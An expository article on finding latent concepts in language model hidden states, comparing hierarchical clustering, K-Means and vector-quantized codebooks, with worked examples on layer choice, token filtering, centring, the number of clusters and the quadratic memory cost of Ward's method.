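# Finding concepts in language model hidden states: hierarchical clustering, K-Means and vector-quantized codebooks

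## What a latent concept is and how one is found

A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming text. It turns each piece of its input into a list of numbers and computes with these lists to produce an output. To find out what a model has learned, researchers can collect many of these lists, group similar ones, and look at the text behind each group. Often the members of a group have something obvious in common, such as being German place names or sums of money. Researchers call such groups latent concepts, "latent" because nobody labelled them beforehand. Studying them is part of interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. Researchers have mainly used three methods to form the groups: hierarchical clustering, K-Means and, most recently, vector-quantized codebooks.

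### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, a much-studied model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Each token enters BERT as a vector of 768 numbers and passes through twelve layers. Each layer takes the vectors for the whole sequence and computes a new vector for each token, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state, also called its representation. A ten-token sentence therefore yields ten hidden states per layer, or 120 in total. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Concept discovery does not change these weights, so the model is called frozen.

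Because of attention, the same word gets a different vector in each sentence. The word "dog" has one hidden state in a sentence about a panda dog running on a road and another in a sentence about a dog that wants the bacon off its back. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) compared the vectors of the same word across sentences in BERT and two other models, and found that they grow less alike from the lower layers to the upper ones. On average, one fixed vector per word could account for less than 5% of the variation among its hidden states. Words like "the" and "of" varied as much as any, despite having few meanings, so the variation must depend more on the variety of contexts than on the number of dictionary senses. Ethayarajh concluded that these models do not simply represent each word with one of a few stored senses. This can be a problem for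 finding concepts by grouping, because if a word's hidden states spread out more or less continuously, a method set to find 600 groups will still return 600, whether or not the data contain 600 clumps.

The models in this literature come in two families. In encoder models, such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa, attention runs in both directions, so a token's hidden state can reflect the tokens before and after it. During training, some of the tokens are hidden (15% in BERT) and the model learns to fill them in. In decoder-only models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, attention runs only backwards, and the model learns to predict the next token. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, that differ only in attention direction and training objective. They note that the field now works almost exclusively on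 decoder-only models, though BERT's base version still had 90 million downloads in March 2025. Much of the evidence about latent concepts comes from encoders and may not carry over to decoder-only models.

The direction of attention also determines which token's hidden state carries the model's decision when it classifies a text. An encoder has a special classification token in front of the text, and a classifier reads that token's last-layer hidden state. This would not work in a decoder-only model, because later tokens can't influence earlier ones and only the last token has access to the entire input. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports results consistent with this for Google's Gemma models. With backward-only attention, reading from the last token worked significantly better than other ways of pooling the token vectors. *Vector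 Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) calls the hidden state that carries the decision, whichever token it belongs to, the task-decision representation.

### From hidden states to concepts

A latent concept is a set of tokens, each in its own context, whose hidden states a method groups together. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) introduces its method, LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), with the word "trump", which can be a verb, a verb with a more specific meaning, part of the name of a tower, or a family name. Clustering the hidden states of a large text separates these uses into different groups, each of which also contains other tokens with nearby hidden states. The word "trump" can belong to several concepts because the members of a concept are occurrences of words, not dictionary entries.

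A concept vector is the average of the hidden states in a latent concept. If concept *k* contains the set of hidden states *C*ₖ, its concept vector is

$$v_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{h \in C_k} h$$

A concept's vector is the average of its members' hidden states. If hidden states had two numbers instead of 768, a concept with the members (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3) would have the vector (2, 4). The average gives the concept a single location, so we can measure how far a new token is from it. We can also remove the vector's direction from a hidden state and see whether the model's prediction changes.

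This definition does not require a group to make sense. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) originally used the term more strictly in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. They treated each cluster as a candidate and called it a concept only if a person could identify a linguistic relation in it, such as a shared suffix, a grammatical role or a topic. They allowed that the remaining clusters might reflect relations that people can't see. The LACOAT paper, like most later work, calls every cluster a latent concept, so someone has to check separately whether a given concept is meaningful.

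### Probing and attribution

Probing is a more common way of examining hidden states than clustering. It starts from a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To probe for parts of speech, one takes text with part-of-speech labels and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden state must contain that information in some form. However, a probe can only detect properties that the researcher thought to test for. A probe for numerals would find them in BERT but would not reveal that the model represents percentages separately from sums of money, a distinction that clustering found. High accuracy can also mislead, since a powerful enough classifier may learn the task by itself. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, add that program code has such rigid and repetitive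 syntax that a probe can score well on it without revealing much about abstraction.

Clustering needs no labels to form its groups. People still exercise judgement when they name the groups afterwards and, less visibly, when they choose the text, layer and number of groups beforehand. Clustering can also miss a property that is easy to read off the hidden states, if the property contributes too little to the distances between them for a group to form around it. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) treats clustering and label-based methods as complementary, which seems right for this reason.

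Attribution methods identify which input tokens contributed to a single prediction. Integrated gradients, a widely used technique, gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens form the explanation. But a highlighted token can be ambiguous. Sharma and colleagues point out that in program code the character "<" may be a comparison, a bracket around a data type, or the start of a PHP tag. The score does not distinguish these uses, but the token's latent concept often does. Clustering, in turn, provides evidence that hidden states contain a distinction, but does not show whether any output depends on it. Attribution helps here because it addresses whether the model used the token at all. LACOAT therefore combines the two methods by selecting the tokens that together account for half of the total attribution and mapping each to its latent concept. Sharma and colleagues use the same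 procedure for code.

### Elman's network and the BERT study

Clustering hidden states is older than today's language models. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, applied cluster analysis to the hidden layer of a small network that predicted strings from an artificial grammar. The best-known early example is Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 and trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict each next word. The input code for a word contained no information about its meaning or part of speech. After six passes through the text, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved about 27,000 hidden vectors. He averaged these into one vector per word and clustered the 29 averages hierarchically. The tree separated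 verbs from nouns, then animate from inanimate nouns, then humans from animals, with smaller groups such as breakable objects and food.

A colleague, Tony Plate, objected that the averaging might produce such a tree by itself. Words of one category occur in similar contexts, so their average vectors would resemble each other even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman responded by clustering all the individual tokens. No occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch, and within the branch for "boy", the occurrences at the start of a sentence were mostly separate from those at the end. Modern methods also group words in context, and they face the same practical problem. Elman explained that he had averaged the vectors largely because 27,000 of them were hard to cluster hierarchically and even harder to draw.

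Some thirty years later Dalvi and colleagues did the same with BERT. They ran 250,000 sentences of news through the model, kept about 210,000 tokens, and used hierarchical clustering to divide each layer's hidden states into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators then examined 279 clusters from the final layer, with the original sentences in view, and judged 243 of them (87.1%) meaningful. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters would make sense if merged with their nearest sibling in the tree. Agreement between annotators was substantial but far from perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 for the first judgment and 0.64 for the second, where 1 is complete agreement. The work produced 174 distinct labels, 152 of them semantic.

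The clusters often made finer distinctions than any standard linguistic scheme. Two sibling clusters separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used as amounts of money. Others divided athletes by sport, or animals by whether they live on land, in the sea or in the air. Less desirable clusters included one that grouped "housekeeper" and "maid" with "mothers" and "aunt", even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's sex, and another that grouped names by region of origin. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a system for judging loan applications should not rely on a grouping like that.

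The same study compared the clusters with established categories, counting a match whenever 90% of a cluster's tokens shared a category. Parts of speech matched 30% of the final-layer clusters and capitalisation 23%, while no other scheme matched more than about 10%. Using only nine coarse parts of speech raised the part-of-speech figure to 50%. Clusters based on shared letter sequences dominated the lowest layers and became less common in higher layers, where grammatical categories were more prominent. This trend is based on automatic labels because annotating every layer by hand was impractical. Sajjad and colleagues repeated the automatic comparison on seven models and found overall matches between 43.6% and 72.4%. The two multilingual models had the highest matches, partly because their tokenizers split words into small fragments and many of their clusters only group tokens with the same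 letters.

The 87.1% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many arbitrary groups of news words the same annotators would have accepted, since people are good at finding a theme in a list of words. It also concerns only one layer of one fairly small encoder. Still, clustering found the split between percentages and money, which nobody would have thought to probe for, and that counts in the method's favour regardless of the exact percentage.

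### The steps of the job

Later studies have changed the models and the grouping methods but have mostly kept the same sequence of work:

1. Extract the hidden states. One runs a body of text through the frozen model and stores the vector of every token at the layer of interest. Where the tokenizer has split a word, one usually averages the vectors of its pieces.
2. Filter them. Frequent words would otherwise swamp the rest, and some methods cannot handle many vectors. LACOAT, for instance, drops words with fewer than five occurrences and keeps at most twenty random occurrences of each remaining word.
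3. Group what is left into *K* latent concepts, where *K* is a number that the researcher sets.
4. Assign new tokens to the existing concepts, so that the concepts can help to explain text that played no part in forming them.
5. Test the result for its cost, for its bearing on the model's predictions, and for whether people can make sense of it.

In the fourth step, Dalvi and colleagues first assigned each new token to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this worked poorly because the clusters had irregular shapes. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on the clusters, and it reached 75% precision on held-out data. To improve precision, they accepted an assignment only when the classifier's confidence exceeded 0.97, although this also discarded some correct ones. They labelled nearly a million more tokens this way.

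Most of the disagreement concerns the third step. Hierarchical clustering starts with every hidden state as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least variance, until *K* groups remain. K-Means places *K* centres among the hidden states, then alternates between assigning each hidden state to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its members. A codebook is a fixed-size set of learned vectors, called codes. A small network re-encodes each hidden state and assigns it to the nearest code. VQLC (Vector Quantized Latent Concept), which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2026, is based on a codebook.

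The VQLC paper also gives the usual comparison of the three methods: hierarchical clustering yields coherent concepts but needs too much memory for large datasets, K-Means handles large datasets but may yield less coherent concepts, and a codebook scales about as well as K-Means without losing quality. These are empirical claims, and there is already evidence against the one about K-Means's coherence. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) ran K-Means and hierarchical clustering on the same hidden states and found K-Means at least as good. They measured agreement with linguistic categories such as parts of speech, which is only one way to measure coherence. But if the result holds more widely, there is less need for a codebook.

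## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the number of concepts

Before grouping hidden states, a researcher has to choose a layer, the tokens to keep, the number of concepts, and whether to rescale the vectors. Papers usually cover these choices in a few lines, but some of the choices affect the result as much as the grouping method does.

### The layer

Most studies of classification use the last layer, because the model's prediction is computed directly from it. In the LACOAT study, Yu and colleagues looked at the concept of the most influential token at layers 0, 6 and 12 of a RoBERTa model that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. At layer 0, the concept contained comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable. At layer 6, it contained negative adjectives and adverbs, which matched the review. At layer 12, the most influential token was the classification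 token, so the concept consisted of whole sentences similar to the input. They judged the last layer's concepts the most informative and used only that layer from then on. They based this judgement on reading examples, and they concede that a concept made of sentences is harder to interpret than a list of words.

The case for using the last layer is stronger when the model has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on labelled examples of one task. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) clustered the hidden states of BERT and two related encoders before and after fine-tuning. Many of the original clusters remained in the lower layers, but almost none remained near the top. After fine-tuning on sentiment, fewer than 5% of the clusters in BERT's final layers still matched a part of speech. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech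 tagging instead, about 84% did, compared with at most 23% in the original model.

In the sentiment models, many upper-layer clusters also became polarised, with at least 95% of their words coming from sentences of the same sentiment, positive or negative. The original models had no such clusters in any layer. Durrani and colleagues then put single words from the most polarised clusters in front of sentences that the model had classified the other way. In BERT this reversed between 41% and 45% of the predictions, so these clusters do reflect something the model responds to. They found no polarised clusters for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), where single words probably matter less.

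This evidence comes from fine-tuned encoders. The LACOAT and VQLC studies prompted their decoder-only models, Llama and Qwen, for the label without fine-tuning them. No training has reorganised these models' upper layers around the task, so there is less reason to expect task-related concepts there, except at the last token.

Using only the last layer also has a drawback. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared every layer of three models on a standard collection of text-embedding tasks, which test how well a vector works for purposes such as search and classification. It reports that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and that the best layer was often about halfway up. Dalvi and colleagues found that the clusters in BERT that match WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, were most common in the bottom layers and declined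 after the middle ones. A study of the last layer alone would therefore miss many groups, such as family relations or directions in space.

Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, object to analysing any single layer. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so the same information appears in several neighbouring layers, and looking at one layer cannot show this. Their codebook therefore learns to predict a higher layer from a lower one. To choose the two layers, they removed a concept's direction from the classification token at the lower layer and measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell. With layers 8 and 12 of RoBERTa, accuracy on movie reviews fell from 88% to 6%, and they chose this pair. Because they removed the direction at layer 8, the result also supports looking below the last layer.

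The other pairs are harder to interpret. With layers 4 and 8, accuracy on movie reviews rose from 54% to 71% after the removal, while on toxic comments it fell from 77% to 17%, a bigger drop than layers 8 and 12 produced on the same data. With layers 0 and 4, little changed. This result could hardly have been different, because at layer 0 the classification token has the same vector in every text, so the classifier was already guessing before the removal. Garg and colleagues conclude that early layers encode few concepts relevant to the task, but the word tokens in those layers may still contain plenty that is relevant.

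The last layer is therefore a sensible choice for explaining a classification, especially in a fine-tuned encoder, but using it alone is a poor way to survey what a model represents.

### The tokens

A few words make up most of any text, and hierarchical clustering runs out of memory on large texts, so researchers discard some tokens. Dalvi and colleagues started with about 5 million tokens. They dropped words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words such as prepositions and pronouns, which left about 210,000. They describe this as a way to cope with the memory limit.

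Later work mostly follows the LACOAT filter, which requires at least five occurrences of a word, keeps at most 20, and exempts classification tokens. Yu and colleagues justify the cap by assuming that a word has at most 20 facets. Even if this is true, 20 random occurrences may not include them all. A sense that accounts for 5% of a word's uses has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being absent from the sample. If it is present, it will usually appear only once or twice, which is too few to form its own group.

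Hawasly and colleagues tested the effect of such filtering by applying K-Means to layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, once with all the tokens and once without words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. The filter removed half the data. Alignment, the share of clusters that match a part-of-speech tag, fell from 27.5% to 22.2%. Coverage, the share of the 45 tags that at least one cluster matches, fell from 55.6% (25 tags) to 28.9% (13 tags).

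Some of this loss was probably unavoidable. A tag such as "determiner" consists of a handful of very common words, and no method can find the tag once the filter has removed them. The test also changed both the mix of words and the amount of data, so a random half of the tokens would have been a useful control. The amount of data seems to matter by itself. Hawasly and colleagues found that, in fine-tuned BERT models, K-Means covered on average about 8 percentage points more of the tags with the full dataset than with a sample of it.

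The Llama result comes from one layer of one model, but it affects how we should read comparisons between methods. In the VQLC study, Yu and colleagues applied the LACOAT filter to all three methods to keep the comparison with LACOAT consistent, although K-Means and codebooks could have processed far more tokens. The comparison is fair in that every method receives the same tokens, but the filter was designed around the memory needs of hierarchical clustering, so it limits what the other two methods can find and hides any benefit they would get from more data.

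### Centring and scaling

Many analyses compare hidden states by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Hidden states from the same layer tend to point in roughly the same direction, even for unrelated words, so a high similarity can be misleading. In Ethayarajh's extreme example, if random words had an average similarity of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a similarity of 0.95 would be less alike than random words. He therefore subtracts the average similarity of random words from his measurements.

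*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes the situation with a simple model, in which the hidden state of token *i* is

$$h_i = \mu + \sigma \epsilon_i$$

Here μ is an offset that all tokens at a layer share, ε is random variation around it, and σ sets the size of the variation. If μ is much longer than the variation, every hidden state points roughly along μ.

A likely reason for the offset is that each layer adds its output to the running vector. Anything a layer adds to every token alike, such as a constant term in its weights, stays in the sum and accumulates. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports measurements that fit this explanation. It averaged the hidden states of each word and then averaged over words. The length of the overall average grew from 35 to 379 across the layers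 of GPT-2, and from 25 to 424 across those of Google's Gemma-2. The typical distance of a word's average from the overall average was about 0.8 times the offset in GPT-2's early and middle layers, 0.6 to 0.7 times in Gemma-2's deeper layers, and only 0.3 times in GPT-2's last layer. The offset is therefore not always overwhelming, but in GPT-2 it dominates most at the last layer, the one concept studies usually choose.

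The offset may also be uneven across coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) broke cosine similarity down by coordinate and found that a few "rogue dimensions" largely determine the similarity of any two tokens.

The usual remedy is to subtract the offset. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, does this before grouping hidden states around observed examples. Each hidden state *a* becomes

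$$\phi(a) = \frac{a - \mu}{\lVert a - \mu \rVert_2}$$

The numerator centres the hidden state, and dividing by the length of this centred vector gives a vector of length 1, so only its direction matters. To estimate μ, Rumbelow scales a sample of hidden states to length 1, averages them and takes the direction of the average. She then multiplies this direction by the average projection of the original hidden states onto it. Scaling first prevents a few very long vectors from determining the direction.

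Suppose there are four hidden states with two numbers each: A = (11, 2), B = (9, 2), C = (11, −2) and D = (9, −2). By this recipe the centre is (10, 0). Subtracting it gives (1, 2), (−1, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, −2), and A ends up as (0.45, 0.89) after scaling. The similarities between A and the others change as follows:

| Pair | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.999 | 0.6 |
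| A and C | 0.936 | −0.6 |
| A and D | 0.922 | −1 |

Before centring, all four look nearly identical. Afterwards, A and D are opposites.

Centring does not change the straight-line distance between two points. A and B stay 2 apart, and A and C stay 4 apart. Hierarchical clustering with Ward's criterion and ordinary K-Means use this distance, so centring alone does not change their groups, though scaling to unit length can. The offset does affect cosine similarity. The K-Means baseline in the VQLC study groups tokens by straight-line distance but assigns new tokens to the concept vector with the highest cosine similarity. These two rules can disagree, and a large offset makes a token's similarities to the different concept vectors nearly equal.

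*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that every concept vector computed as a K-Means centre of uncentred hidden states also contains the offset, so two such vectors can have a high cosine similarity without representing similar things. Using cosine similarity to check whether two runs found the same concepts will therefore overstate their agreement. Removing a concept vector's direction from a hidden state also removes much of the shared offset, along with whatever is specific to the concept.

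Centring does not always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tested whether distances between a model's vectors for 169 demographic groups agreed with survey data. At layer 17, centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301. But the comparisons that mattered for the study were within one type of group, such as combinations of age and party. Centring lowered the correlation within all three types tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375, so the study used the uncentred vectors.

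### The number of concepts

Studies have set *K*, the number of concepts, at values that differ by a factor of two and a half:

| Study | Material | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | News text, BERT | 1,000 |
| Durrani and colleagues | Sentiment, inference and hate speech | 600, checked against 1,000 |
| Hawasly and colleagues | Three tagging tasks | 600 |
| Yu and colleagues, LACOAT | Part-of-speech tagging and toxicity | 600 |
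| Yu and colleagues, LACOAT | Sentiment and inference | 400 |
| Garg and colleagues | Sentiment, toxicity and news topics | 400 |
| Yu and colleagues, VQLC | Sentiment, toxicity and news topics | 400 |

The standard statistical rules for choosing *K* have not helped here. The elbow rule plots the spread within clusters against *K* and picks the point after which adding clusters reduces the spread only slightly. The silhouette rule scores each point by how much closer it is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, and picks the *K* with the best average score. When Durrani and colleagues tried both, the elbow rule produced many clusters with fewer than five words, while the silhouette rule gave just 10 clusters. Dalvi and colleagues also found both rules unreliable. The hidden states may not contain a definite number of natural clusters.

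Researchers have tried several values of *K*, the number of clusters, and checked the results for problems. Dalvi and colleagues took many clusters of more than 1,000 tokens as a sign that *K* was too low, and many clusters with fewer than five distinct words as a sign that it was too high. Very small clusters also distort the alignment scores. Durrani and colleagues note that a cluster containing only "bad" and "worse" counts as a perfect match for "adjective", so a method can improve its score by splitting the data into very small clusters. They therefore count only clusters with more than five distinct words.

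The upper limit is less useful, because cluster size depends on the amount of data. Dalvi and colleagues' clusters averaged about 210 tokens. Hawasly and colleagues ran K-Means on 906,000 tokens with *K* still at 600, so their clusters averaged about 1,500. That is well above the limit, yet the clusters agreed with part-of-speech tags better than those from the smaller dataset.

Durrani and colleagues obtained the same patterns with 600 and 1,000 clusters, which suggests that broad findings, such as the loss of grammatical clusters in upper layers, don't depend heavily on the number of clusters, *K*. Explanations of single predictions may be more sensitive to *K*, because they depend on which particular words share a concept. For example, a low *K* could merge the percentages and sums of money that Dalvi and colleagues found in separate clusters.

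The data can also determine the number of groups. Exemplar Partitioning starts a new group whenever a hidden state is too far from every existing one, so the researcher sets a distance instead of *K*. On one layer of Gemma-2, Rumbelow obtained from 226 to 18,674 groups, depending on the distance. For each of 500 given concepts, she then tested how well the best group could pick out texts containing that concept, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.889 with 226 groups, 0.919 with 686, 0.937 with 5,796 and 0.930 with 18,674. The highest score came with far more groups than the 400 to 1,000 concepts in the clustering studies, though a larger set also offers more candidates to choose from.

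Yu and colleagues ran the one direct test for codebooks, training VQLC with 200, 400 and 800 codes on AG News (news items in four topics) using RoBERTa. They measured confidence change, which is how much the model's confidence moves when they remove a concept's direction. Confidence change was 0.720 with 200 codes, 0.729 with 400 and 0.712 with 800, and the share of predictions that changed was 82%, 88% and 79% respectively. They kept 400, which was also the number of clusters in their LACOAT baseline.

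These differences are small, but they matter because the methods' scores are also close. In the main results for the same data and model, VQLC scored 0.726, hierarchical clustering 0.722 and K-Means 0.718. Going from 400 to 800 codes lowers VQLC's score by 0.017, which is more than its 0.008 lead over K-Means and would have put it last.

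## Hierarchical clustering and why its memory grows quadratically

Hierarchical clustering lets a researcher choose *K* after the grouping is finished, because the algorithm builds a complete tree of groups that can be cut at any level. Its drawback is its memory use, which Dalvi and colleagues put at about 400 GB for 200,000 hidden states. They discarded most of their text for this reason. The requirement comes from how common software stores distances. The method itself can run in far less memory, although it remains slow.

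### Ward's criterion on five points

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Treat every hidden state as a cluster of its own.
2. Compute the cost of merging each pair of clusters.
3. Merge the cheapest pair.
4. Compute the cost of merging the new cluster with each of the others.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until one cluster contains everything.

With *N* hidden states this takes *N* − 1 merges.

Ward's criterion defines the cost of a merge as the amount of spread it adds, where the spread of a cluster is the sum of the squared distances between its members and their mean. For clusters *A* and *B* with means *ā* and *b̄*, the cost is

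$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \bar a - \bar b \rVert^2$$

where |*A*| is the number of members of *A*. The fraction makes large clusters expensive to merge. It is 1/2 for two single points and 50 for two clusters of 100 points, so at the same distance the larger merge costs a hundred times as much.

Take the points 0, 1, 5, 6 and 20. Joining 0 to 1 costs ½ × 1² = 0.5, and so does joining 5 to 6. Every other pair costs at least 8, so these are the first two merges. The clusters {0, 1} and {5, 6} have means of 0.5 and 5.5, and joining them costs (2 × 2)/4 × 5² = 25. Joining {5, 6} to 20 would cost (2 × 1)/3 × 14.5², or about 140, and joining {0, 1} to 20 would cost about 254. The third merge therefore produces {0, 1, 5, 6}, and the point 20 joins last, at a cost of 231.2. The tree looks like this, with the cost at each merge:

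```
0  ──┐
     ├─ 0.5 ──┐
1  ──┘        │
              ├─ 25 ──┐
5  ──┐        │       │
     ├─ 0.5 ──┘       ├─ 231.2
6  ──┘                │
                      │
20 ───────────────────┘
```

Keeping only the first *N* − *K* merges gives *K* clusters from *N* points. Here, two merges give the three clusters {0, 1}, {5, 6} and {20}, and a third merge leaves two clusters, {0, 1, 5, 6} and {20}.

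Software may report different heights for the same tree. *The fastcluster package* (Müllner, 2025), the manual for a widely used clustering library, defines the height of a Ward merge in Python as the square root of twice the cost above, which would make the heights in the example 1, 1, 7.1 and 21.5. R has two versions of Ward's method. "ward.D" expects squared distances and "ward.D2" expects ordinary ones, so running "ward.D" on ordinary distances does not apply Ward's criterion.

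### What the tree offers

A flat grouping is a list of clusters, while a tree also shows which clusters belong together. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and one of British rock bands can be siblings within a larger cluster of rock bands. The annotators' judgements of sibling clusters in BERT suggest that such larger groups are often meaningful too.

One can also cut the tree at several values of *K* without running the clustering again. With cuts at 600 and 1,000 clusters, each of the 1,000 clusters lies entirely inside one of the 600. Two separate runs of K-Means would not guarantee this nesting.

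The algorithm needs no random starting point, so the same data normally give the same tree, but ties can lead to different trees. Given the points 0, 2, 3 and 5, the algorithm first joins 2 to 3. The points 0 and 5 are then equally far from this pair, and the software has to pick one to add next. Müllner warns that ties and rounding errors can, in extreme cases, change the whole result.

The method never undoes a merge, and the same four points show why this is a weakness. However the tie is broken, the two clusters have a total spread of 4.67. The grouping {0, 2} and {3, 5} has a spread of only 4, but the algorithm can't reach it after joining 2 to 3. Cutting the tree into *K* clusters therefore may not give the best grouping for that *K*, even by Ward's measure.

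### Where the memory goes

Each of *N* points forms a pair with *N* − 1 others. This counts every pair twice, so the number of distinct pairs is

$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

Five points have 10 distances between them and 200,000 points have about 20 billion. Software usually stores a distance as an 8-byte number, so 200,000 tokens need 160 GB and 500,000 need about 1 TB. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the memory. The hidden states themselves take up much less space, because each new token adds only one more vector. The following figures assume vectors of 768 numbers, as in BERT, also at 8 bytes per number:

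| Tokens | All pairwise distances | The hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 GB | 0.06 GB |
| 200,000 | 160 GB | 1.2 GB |
| 500,000 | 1,000 GB | 3.1 GB |
| 906,000 | 3,300 GB | 5.6 GB |

The last row is the size of the largest part-of-speech dataset on which Hawasly and colleagues ran K-Means.

Dalvi and colleagues' estimate of 400 GB is more than twice the 160 GB in the table. A second copy of the distances would explain most of the difference. Müllner (2011), in *Modern hierarchical, agglomerative clustering algorithms*, notes that the usual algorithm for Ward's method overwrites the distances as it runs, so keeping the originals requires a working copy. Two copies take 320 GB. His library has an option to overwrite the originals instead, which saves about half the memory, but memory use still grows quadratically.

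Software stores the distances because they make merging easy. After merging clusters *I* and *J*, it can work out the cost of joining the result to any other cluster *L* from three costs it already has:

$$\Delta(I \cup J, L) = \frac{(|I|+|L|)\,\Delta(I,L) + (|J|+|L|)\,\Delta(J,L) - |L|\,\Delta(I,J)}{|I|+|J|+|L|}$$

In the five-point example, joining 0 to 5 increases the within-cluster sum of squares by 12.5, joining 1 to 5 increases it by 8, and joining 0 to 1 increases it by 0.5. The increase from joining {0, 1} to 5 is therefore (2 × 12.5 + 2 × 8 − 0.5)/3 = 13.5, which matches the original definition. The update does not use the hidden states. With other coefficients, the same kind of formula covers other merging criteria, so it suits a general-purpose library.

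### The time cost

The simplest version of the algorithm searches all remaining pairs before every merge, so the number of steps grows with the cube of *N*, written O(*N*³). For 200,000 tokens, that is more than a quadrillion comparisons.

The nearest-neighbour chain algorithm reduces this to O(*N*²). It starts at any cluster, moves to the nearest cluster under the merge criterion, and repeats this until it reaches two clusters that are each other's nearest. It merges these two and continues from the rest of the chain. Starting from 20 in the example, the chain goes to 6 and then to 5. The nearest cluster to 5 is 6, so the algorithm merges them, although it has not yet examined the pair 0 and 1.

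Merging in this order is safe because of reducibility, which means that a merged cluster is never closer to a third cluster, in linkage distance, than the nearer of its two parts was. Two clusters that are each other's nearest neighbors therefore remain so when other clusters merge. Sorting the finished merges by linkage distance gives the same tree as the simple algorithm, apart from ties.

Standard software was slow to adopt the faster algorithm. A comparison on Müllner's *fastcluster* website lists an early version of the Python library SciPy and several R packages as taking cubic time for Ward's method. The documentation for SciPy 1.0.0 gives O(*N*²) time with the chain algorithm, but also O(*N*²) memory for every merging criterion the library offers.

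Hawasly and colleagues give the time as O(*N*²(*D* + log *N*)), where *D* is the number of coordinates in a vector. The *D* appears because computing each distance uses every coordinate. The logarithm comes from versions that keep candidate merges in a sorted queue, which the chain algorithm doesn't need. With *D* = 768, computing the distances probably takes much of the time.

### Clustering without storing the distances

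Ward's cost for merging two clusters depends only on their sizes and means, so a program can store one mean and one count per cluster and compute each cost when needed. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* (2011) traces the distinction between such "stored data" programs and "stored dissimilarity" programs to a textbook from 1973.

Hierarchical clustering provably needs at least quadratic time when its input is a list of distances. Müllner explains that changing any one distance can change the tree, so an algorithm has to read them all. The proof doesn't apply when the input is a set of vectors, because that input has only *N* × *D* numbers.

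Müllner's fastcluster library includes a routine of this kind for Ward's method. The routine's memory grows with *N* × *D*, so 200,000 BERT hidden states would need a few gigabytes instead of hundreds. According to the manual, it is mathematically equivalent to the ordinary routine, and the results can differ only because of ties and rounding. Ward's method therefore doesn't require quadratic memory, although the usual implementation uses it.

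The routine does not save time in the same way. It still compares each cluster with the others, and its worst-case running time is cubic. Müllner removed the chain algorithm from the routine because he could not be sure that it would always handle rounding in recomputed distances, according to the change log on CRAN, the archive of R packages. The replacement keeps a list of candidate neighbours and searches again when a candidate is out of date. In Müllner's tests with stored distances, the two algorithms took about equally long on up to 20,000 points, so the cubic case may be rare. But his test data were random mixtures of bell-shaped clusters in at most 200 dimensions, and hidden states may behave differently.

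Another R package, Rclusterpp, kept the chain approach. In *An Introduction to Rclusterpp*, Linderman (2013) reports O(*N*²*D*) time and O(*ND*) memory for Ward's method, with results meant to be identical to those of R's standard function. On 5,000 points with 10 coordinates each, Rclusterpp took 0.18 seconds, fastcluster's ordinary routine 2.6 seconds and R's standard function 199 seconds. Rclusterpp was the fastest in this test even though it recomputes distances, partly because it used several processor cores. BERT's hidden states have 77 times as many coordinates, so each distance would take far longer to recompute.

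*Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (2011) cites a 1998 paper on databases of chemical structures that describes Ward's method as in common use on sets of a few hundred thousand items. Dalvi and colleagues limited themselves to a sample of about 210,000 tokens, which is in the same range.

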